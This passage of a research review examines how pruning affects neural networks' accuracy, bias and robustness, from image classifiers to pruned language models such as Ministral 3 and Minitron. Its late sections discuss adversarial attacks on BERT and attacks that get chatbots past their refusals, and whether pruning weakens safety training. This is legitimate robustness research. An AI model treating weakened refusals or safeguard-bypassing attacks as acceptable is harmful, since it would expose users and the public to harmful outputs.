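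Training on damaged images restored most of the lost prune potential. The training program either left each image clean or applied one of eight types of damage at random, and the tests used other types. ResNet-20's average prune potential on the unseen types rose from 66.7% to 84.7%, and its lowest from 0% to 72.6%. VGG-16 reached 97.0% on average and 96.8% at worst. The pruned networks evidently had enough capacity to handle damaged images but had not learned to do so from clean images.

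However, the unseen damage was fairly similar to the damage in training. For example, the networks were trained on two kinds of noise and then tested on a third. Robust training also gave mixed results with the simplest form of filter pruning, which removes the same share of filters from every layer, starting with the smallest. With this method, robust training raised ResNet-110's average prune potential on damaged images from 68.5% to 81.7% but lowered VGG-16's from 66.3% to 41.5%. A method that estimates each filter's effect on the next layer gave the robustly trained VGG-16 a much higher prune potential, 79.8%.

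### Classes, images and groups that suffer most

Average accuracy can also hide damage on clean images. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet at each of several sparsities to separate the effects of pruning from chance differences between runs. They used magnitude pruning, removing weights gradually during training.

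A class counted as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. An image counted as affected if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among 30 unpruned ones.

| Change to the network | Clean accuracy (%) | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images affected, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
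| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |

Some of these effects are probably due to chance. The statistical test used a 5% threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear affected even if pruning did nothing. Rounding the weights to 16 bits barely changes a network, yet it affected about as many classes and images as removing 30% of the weights. Removing 70% or 90% affected far more. Some of the affected classes did better than average, but the losses were larger than the gains and fell on fewer classes.

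To find out what the affected images had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones pruning had affected. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others. About 44% of the affected images required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. So pruning does most damage to difficult images, some of which have doubtful labels.

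Pruning lowered accuracy more on corrupted images than on clean ones. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on clean images and by 5 on artificially brightened ones. On images with impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, accuracy fell by 17 points, from 42.2% to 25.3%.

Pruning can also affect groups of people differently. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18s to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The table shows how the error changed for each group, with the figures after pruning calculated from the relative increases reported in the paper.

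| Group | Error before pruning (%) | Error after pruning (%) | Relative increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30 | 6.61 | 25 |
| Men | 2.37 | 2.95 | 24 |
| Women | 7.15 | 8.91 | 25 |
| Young people | 5.17 | 6.24 | 21 |
| Older people | 5.73 | 7.78 | 36 |
| Young men | 2.28 | 2.46 | 8 |
| Older men | 2.50 | 3.73 | 49 |

The paper concludes that pruning consistently does more harm to under-represented groups. The evidence is fairly clear for age, since error rose more for older people in both relative terms and percentage points. For sex, the evidence depends on the measure. Overall error rose by about a quarter for both men and women. The share of men wrongly classified as blond rose by half, but only from 0.93% to about 1.4%, while the share for women rose by 6%. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. The unpruned networks already failed to recognise 63% of blond men as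 blond, and pruning raised that to about 68%.

Averages can also hide the effects of compression on language models. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* measures bias separately for each demographic group, because opposite changes can cancel out in an overall score. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found that the overall bias score hardly changed as compression increased, but the scores for individual groups sometimes changed a lot, with no clear pattern.

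Both image studies compared pruned networks with unpruned ones, so they can't separate the effect of pruning from the effect of being small. A small network trained from scratch might fail on the same images and groups, or on more of them. If it failed on more, pruning a larger network could still be the better way to get a small one, even though pruning makes the larger network worse.

### Pruned networks that beat their parents

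In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) suspected that the poor results came from the choice of pruning method. They tested six methods on CIFAR-10, using five parent networks, five sparsities from 50% to 95%, and five runs of each combination. They measured robustness as average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 types of image corruption.

The methods fall into three families:

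- Traditional methods prune once after training and then fine-tune, or prune gradually during training.
- Rewinding methods alternate between pruning and retraining. Weight rewinding returns the surviving weights to their values from early in training before each round. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the current weights and restarts only the learning-rate schedule.
- Initialisation methods search for a good subnetwork among random weights and never train the weights themselves. Edge-popup is one of them. Another, biprop, also reduces each weight to one of two values.

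Traditional pruning made networks less robust than the networks they were pruned from, especially at high sparsity, in line with the earlier studies. Rewinding gave moderate gains in both clean accuracy and robustness. The initialisation methods gave the largest gains in robustness, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy.

Diffenderfer and colleagues found the same ranking when they added wave patterns of different frequencies to the images. In a network with 80% of its weights removed, the initialisation methods reduced the error at nearly all frequencies, by up to 50 points, while traditional pruning raised it by 10 points at some frequencies.

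Longer training may explain part of the advantage of rewinding. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, so removing 95% takes 14 rounds, and each round repeats most of the training schedule. By the end, the pruned network has had more than 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 160 for the unpruned one. Jin and colleagues found that extra training explained why pruned networks beat the networks they were pruned from on clean, correctly labelled data. Diffenderfer and colleagues did not give the unpruned network the same extra training.

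This explanation doesn't fit the initialisation methods, which used only 250 passes. Tests of edge-popup with full-precision weights also suggested that the method's gains did not come only from restricting weights to two values. The paper does not establish why these methods work better.

The losses that Liebenwein and colleagues found are also puzzling, because their procedure was essentially learning-rate rewinding. Diffenderfer and colleagues note that the losses were larger in smaller networks, and argue that pruning improves robustness only if the parent has enough surplus parameters. The two groups also measured different things. Prune potential can drop because of a small loss on one type of damage, even if the average over all 15 types improves.

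*A Winning Hand* gives some support to the idea that parent size matters. At high sparsities, subnetworks from the initialisation methods became more robust as the parent grew within an architecture family. However, Diffenderfer and colleagues fixed the percentage of weights removed rather than the size of the pruned network. Removing 95% of the weights from a parent twice as large leaves a pruned network twice as large, which might be more robust for that reason alone.

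The main results compare each pruned network with its own unpruned version. The sparsities used would also allow a fairer test between pruned networks of equal size, because a parent with four times as many weights, pruned by 95%, ends up the same size as the smaller parent pruned by 80%.

The study's closest comparison between a pruned network and a different unpruned one used a WideResNet-18 and a ResNeXt-29. The WideResNet-18, with 96% of its weights removed using learning-rate rewinding, scored 91.24% on CIFAR-10-C. That was more than two points above the unpruned ResNeXt-29, which was smaller than the WideResNet-18 before pruning. Both networks were trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image. But they had different architectures and very different amounts of training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of starting with a larger network.

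Pruning can also help indirectly, by saving enough memory to use several networks. Diffenderfer and colleagues combined six pruned WideResNets, three trained with AugMix and three with added noise. For each batch of test images, the system used the three networks whose training images were more similar to the batch. It reached 96.8% accuracy on clean images and 92.75% on damaged ones, which was the best result at the time. It needed 53.58 megabytes, compared with 94.12 for the previous best system, although that saving would require specialised hardware in practice.

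### Pruning for unfamiliar domains

Test data can differ from training data in ways other than image damage. In domain generalisation, a network trains on several kinds of images, or domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, then classifies a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. *Domain-Aware Pruning*, from August 2026, uses the differences between the training domains to decide which weights to remove.

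The idea is that a weight is more likely to be useful in a new domain if all the training domains push it in the same direction. For *K* training domains with loss gradients *g*₁ to *g*_K, each weight *w* gets the score

$$S[w] = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}(g_i[w])\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j[w])$$

With three domains, the score is −1 if all three gradients have the same sign and +1/3 if one disagrees. The method averages these scores over time and combines them with a second score for each weight, learned by training the mask. It is more likely to keep a weight when *S* is low. The weights stay fixed at their values in the parent, with no fine-tuning afterwards.

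The experiments used a ResNet-50 and five collections of images. Average accuracy on unseen domains across them was 65.7% for the parent, 65.9% with 20% or 40% of the weights removed, and 62.2% with 80% removed. The largest gains came with 40% removed. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 69.9% on OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four styles, and from 85.7% to 87.8% on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

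An engineer who can't test on the new domain has to choose the sparsity some other way. When the researchers chose it by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, the pruned network beat its parent on only two of the five collections:

| Collection | Parent (%) | Pruned network (%) | Average share of weights removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 87.0 | 63 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 73.6 | 79 |
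| OfficeHome | 67.7 | 64.2 | 74 |
| TerraIncognita | 54.2 | 47.1 | 73 |
| DomainNet | 43.6 | 43.9 | 76 |

This rule led to high sparsities because accuracy on the familiar domains stayed high well past the sparsity at which accuracy on the new domain began to fall. Training the mask without comparing domains worked almost as well at low sparsity, and did worse only when few weights remained.

The paper compares its pruned networks only with full-size unpruned ones. It lists robustness to natural corruptions among the method's benefits, but its experiments do not test this.

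Its adversarial tests were fairly weak, using at most ten steps of PGD. On the unseen PACS domains, with a budget of 2/255, the network with 80% of its weights removed scored 46.2% under PGD, compared with 24.4% for the network it was pruned from. At the usual budget of 8/255, both scored about 4%.

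## Language models pruned from larger ones

Pruning is now a common way to make small language models. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. In each layer, parts called attention heads combine information from different words, and a block of neurons then processes the result. A developer can shrink a transformer by removing whole layers, making the layers narrower, or setting individual weights to zero. Researchers have studied how pruning affects a model's abilities much more than how it affects the model's resistance to attack.

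### Larger parents, trained for equal time

In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) made an early case for starting with a large transformer. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words, with 3 to 24 layers and widths of 256 to 1,536. Each version trained for one million seconds, about 12 days. The larger ones completed fewer steps in that time but learned more from each.

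Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and pruned them in rounds. In each round they removed another 15% of the weights, starting with the smallest, and fine-tuned the rest for at most one pass through the data. Among networks with the same number of weights left, the most accurate usually came from a larger parent that had lost more of its weights. This comparison of parent sizes supports the overparameterisation claim for clean accuracy. They describe large models as more robust to compression, but they mean only that these models lose less accuracy when pruned, and they did not test the models against attacks.

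The parent's shape mattered as well as its size. A parent with 24 layers of width 768 usually gave better results than one with 12 layers of width 1,536, although the wider one has about twice as many weights in its layers. Large models also needed plenty of data. When trained on only 1% of the text, the largest ones overfitted and did worse than smaller ones even before compression.

The larger models had completed fewer training steps, so they might have been easier to compress only because they were less fully trained. Li and colleagues tested this by taking models at different stages of training and rounding their weights to 4 bits. Accuracy fell by about the same amount at each stage, but they did not repeat the test with pruning.

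### Families of pruned models

Several developers now release families of pruned models. *Ministral 3* (2026) presents models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, all made from a parent with 24 billion. The developers pruned the parent to 14 billion parameters, then pruned that model to 8 billion, and that one to 3 billion. After each pruning, they trained the smaller model by distillation, with the original parent as the teacher. They trained the models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 36 trillion for Qwen 3, a competing family.

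The table gives scores in per cent on tests of general knowledge (MMLU-Redux), recall of facts (TriviaQA) and mathematics (MATH).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | MMLU-Redux | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1, the parent | 24 | 82.7 | 79.3 | 55.8 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 82.0 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 14 | 83.7 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| Ministral 3 | 8 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 | 79.4 | 63.9 | 57.6 |
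| Ministral 3 | 3 | 73.5 | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 4 | 75.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

Factual recall fell fastest as the models shrank. All three pruned models beat their parent at mathematics, presumably because of what they learned in the further training. The comparison with Qwen 3 can't isolate the effect of pruning, because the two families trained on different data. The figure of 1 to 3 trillion tokens also excludes the tokens used to train the parent.

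Accounts of Minitron, Nvidia's method for pruning and distilling language models, also leave out part of the training required. According to *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), Minitron needs less than 3% of the original training data and produces models that score up to 16% higher on MMLU, a knowledge test, than models of the same size trained from scratch. *UniComp* (2026) puts the total for one 4-billion-parameter Minitron model at about 194 billion tokens, including 100 billion used to prepare the teacher.

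The developers of Ministral 3 found that a stronger teacher did not produce a stronger student in this stage of training, and *DistilQwen2.5* (2025) reports diminishing returns as teachers grew from 14 to 72 billion parameters. These results concern learning from a teacher's outputs, so they are weak evidence about the value of inheriting weights from a larger parent.

### A controlled comparison with training from scratch

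Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, also counted the tokens used to train the parent. They trained a model with the architecture of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned it from 8 billion parameters to about 4.5 billion, and trained the result on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained networks with the pruned model's structure from random weights, using either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. Where pruning had removed individual weights, the networks trained from scratch used the same mask.

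The table gives average accuracy in per cent over eight tests of common sense, science and reading.

| Method | What it removes | Pruned | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, depth | Layers | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Minitron, width | Width of layers | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | Attention heads and neurons | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | Width of layers | 65.9 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
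| Wanda | Single weights | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| SparseGPT | Single weights | 67.5 | 61.9 | 66.3 |

With 50 billion training tokens each, the pruned networks were 3.7 to 8.8 points ahead. With 250 billion tokens in total on each side, the gap almost closed. Xu and colleagues conclude that only removing single weights keeps an advantage at this larger total, much as Liu, Sun and colleagues had found for image networks on ImageNet. But FLAP, a structured method, which removes whole groups of weights, kept the largest lead in average score, at 1.4 points. Leads of this size are uncertain because each average has a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points and Xu and colleagues trained each network only once.

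Training on equal numbers of tokens also doesn't equalise computation, because the parent needs nearly twice as many operations per token as a structurally pruned network. The computation used in the whole pruning process could train the small network from scratch on about 425 billion tokens. Going from 250 to 500 billion tokens raised accuracy by 1.3 points for the network with half the parent's layers, and a similar gain would nearly eliminate FLAP's lead. This may not matter to a developer who can download a finished parent, since someone else has already trained it.

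Xu and colleagues found that heavier pruning reduced the benefit of starting from a trained parent much more when they removed layers than when they narrowed them. When they removed layers, the advantage over training from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens fell from 3.7 points at 50% pruning to zero at 81%, where only 2 of the 32 layers remained. When they narrowed the layers, it fell from 6.4 to 5.1 points.

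They also varied how well trained the parent was. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, averaged 74.0% before pruning, against 68.6% for the parent trained on 200 billion. After they removed half the layers from each and trained both on 500 billion more tokens, the pruned networks scored 69.2% and 68.1%, so the one from Llama kept only about a fifth of its parent's lead. A network trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens scored 67.3%.

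These parents were all the same size. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025) studied ten models of 1.3 to 30 billion parameters. They fitted formulas that predict a pruned model's performance from its performance before pruning and the share of parameters removed. The average error was below 7% on cases outside the fitted range. Such formulas could help a developer choose between a large parent that needs heavy pruning and a smaller one that needs less, but they do not predict how well a small model trained from scratch would perform.

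### Robust subnetworks of BERT

Most tests of pruned language models under attack use BERT, an older and much smaller transformer that developers fine-tune for tasks such as sorting reviews. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies from 2021 in which compressed versions of BERT were less robust than the full model. One attributed this to overfitting on examples that a model can solve with a shortcut.

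Zheng and colleagues looked for subnetworks that resist attack better than the full model. They fine-tuned BERT, froze its weights and searched for a mask that gives a low loss under attack. HYDRA does the same for image networks, but Zheng and colleagues added a penalty on the expected share of weights that the mask keeps. The attack changes the numbers that represent the words, because gradient methods can't adjust the words themselves. During the search, each entry of the mask can lie between 0 and 1, but more than 90% end up very close to 0 or 1. They then removed the weights with the lowest entries, reset the others to their values from before fine-tuning, and fine-tuned them on ordinary text.

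In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) removed whole attention heads and neurons. They gave each one an importance score and trained the scores and weights together on adversarial examples. The set of important heads and neurons settled after 0.15 to 0.3 of a pass through the data, so they could stop the search early, prune, and finish with ordinary fine-tuning. This made training 7 to 14 times faster than full adversarial training with PGD.

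The next table gives clean and robust accuracy for judging whether film reviews (IMDB) or single sentences from reviews (SST-2) are positive, and for sorting news by topic (AG News). The attack replaces important words with similar ones until the model's answer changes. An ordinary subnetwork is one chosen without an attacker.

| Data | What pruning removed | Full BERT | Ordinary subnetwork | Random subnetwork | Robust subnetwork |
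|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 20% of weights | 94.1/12.2 | 94.0/7.2 | 93.1/7.4 | 93.8/55.6 |
| AG News | 40% of weights | 94.7/14.9 | 93.7/11.0 | 94.0/6.3 | 94.9/28.5 |
| SST-2 | 30% of weights | 92.0/5.0 | 92.1/4.1 | 83.2/2.4 | 90.9/26.7 |
| IMDB | Heads and neurons | 92.1/11.8 | 91.9/3.4 | 91.1/6.2 | 91.8/63.8 |
| AG News | Heads and neurons | 94.6/28.6 | 94.5/32.8 | 94.0/19.4 | 94.4/41.0 |
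| SST-2 | Heads and neurons | 92.2/17.9 | 92.3/13.4 | 90.9/9.1 | 92.8/28.8 |

As in image networks, the choice of what to remove had a large effect on robustness but little effect on clean accuracy. The share removed from each layer was especially important. Xi and colleagues' IMDB network scored 91.5/1.2 when they removed the same share of heads and neurons from every layer, and 91.7/63.8 when they let the shares differ between layers.

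Both groups also kept the robust mask but replaced the inherited weights with random ones. Robust accuracy on IMDB fell to 0.2% in one study and 0% in the other. These drops could reflect the loss of BERT's long training on general text rather than a benefit of inheriting weights from a larger network. Neither study includes the fairer control, which would train a smaller BERT on the same general text before fine-tuning it.

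The network did not always need to be sparse to be robust. In another test, Zheng and colleagues kept BERT at full size and randomised only the weights that the robust mask would have removed. After ten passes of fine-tuning instead of three, this network reached 27.5% robust accuracy on SST-2, slightly more than the pruned network's 26.7%. On IMDB it reached only 18.6%.

The unpruned model's robust accuracy on SST-2 also differed between the two studies, at 5.0% in one and 17.9% in the other under the same type of attack. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes, which may explain part of the difference. Gaps of a few points between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is more robust than another.

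These networks kept at least 60% of their weights, while the image networks often kept 10% or less. Xi and colleagues report that robustness drops sharply when pruning goes too far, and Zheng and colleagues found that at very high sparsity their robust subnetworks were no better than ordinary ones.

### Robustness and the size of the model

If a larger parent makes a pruned language model more robust, one reason could be that large models are more robust to begin with. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this on Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned most of the models as classifiers and attacked them by adding text to the input. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the example correctly beforehand, so a weak model's ordinary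 mistakes did not count as a lack of robustness.

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust in some tasks but not in others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. The link between size and robustness was even weaker in Qwen2.5.

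Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total. Models that started out more robust remained so, but their advantage did not grow.

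Model size mattered more when the attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia spam classifiers against attacks that added text at the end of the message, then tested them with the text placed a little earlier. Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones kept less. No model was reliably protected when the text came at the beginning.

Attackers had the advantage at every model size tested. When a defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate without doubling theirs. This advantage shrank as models grew, so attacking very large models might eventually take more computation than defending them.

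This may give developers a reason to train a large model adversarially before pruning it, since the large model would need fewer attacked examples to learn from. But Howe and colleagues did not prune any models, and in the image experiments, pruning removed much of a large network's extra robustness.

### Refusals and abilities

For a chatbot, robustness also includes refusing harmful requests when a user tries to get around its safety training. Howe and colleagues measured this in the chat versions of Qwen2.5. Before any attack, the model with 0.5 billion parameters refused about 56% of harmful requests, and the one with 14 billion refused about 98%. When attacks were applied to requests a model had refused, they succeeded less often on larger models. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models had received safety training, and larger models may learn from it more efficiently. None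 of the models was a pruned copy of another, so the trend does not show how pruning would affect refusals.

Testing that would require measuring refusal both with and without an attack. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests before pruning and 60 afterwards, and an attack overcomes 20% of the refusals in each case. Under attack, the original model answers 24 of the 100 requests and the pruned model answers 52. The pruned model's safety training has weakened, even though its remaining refusals are as hard to overcome as before.

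A pruned model that has lost some of its safety training may still look safe if it has also lost ability, because a model that can't write a working program can't write a harmful one either. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), a Minitron model with half of its parent's layers removed kept only 49% of the parent's score on school mathematics problems and 34% of its score on short programming tasks, even after further training on about 94 billion tokens. Tests of refusal after pruning should therefore include harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

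The risk of pruning away existing safety training arises mainly when a developer starts from a finished chatbot. The Minitron model is a version from before any alignment training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Ministral 3 models receive their instruction training after pruning. If such a model refuses too little, the cause may be the later training rather than the pruning.

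*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) offers indirect evidence about truthfulness by comparing Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by pruning and distillation, with TinyLlama-1.1B, which its developers trained from scratch. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations scored 0.831 for both models at telling true statements from false ones. Pruning apparently did not remove this information, although the two models also differ in their training data. The comparison does not test honesty, because a model can represent the truth internally and still give a false answer.

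### The missing parent-size comparison

Li and colleagues varied the parent network's size and compared pruned networks with equal numbers of remaining weights, but measured only accuracy. Howe and colleagues measured robustness across a wide range of sizes without pruning. The two studies of BERT combined pruning with attacks, but used a single parent size. None of these experiments measured robustness while varying the parent's size and keeping the target size fixed, so they do not test the overparameterisation claim for language models.

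The Pythia models would suit a test of whether pruning a larger language model gives a more robust small one, because all ten were trained on the same text. Researchers could prune several of the larger models to the size of a smaller one, then give the pruned models and the original small model the same further training, including adversarial training.
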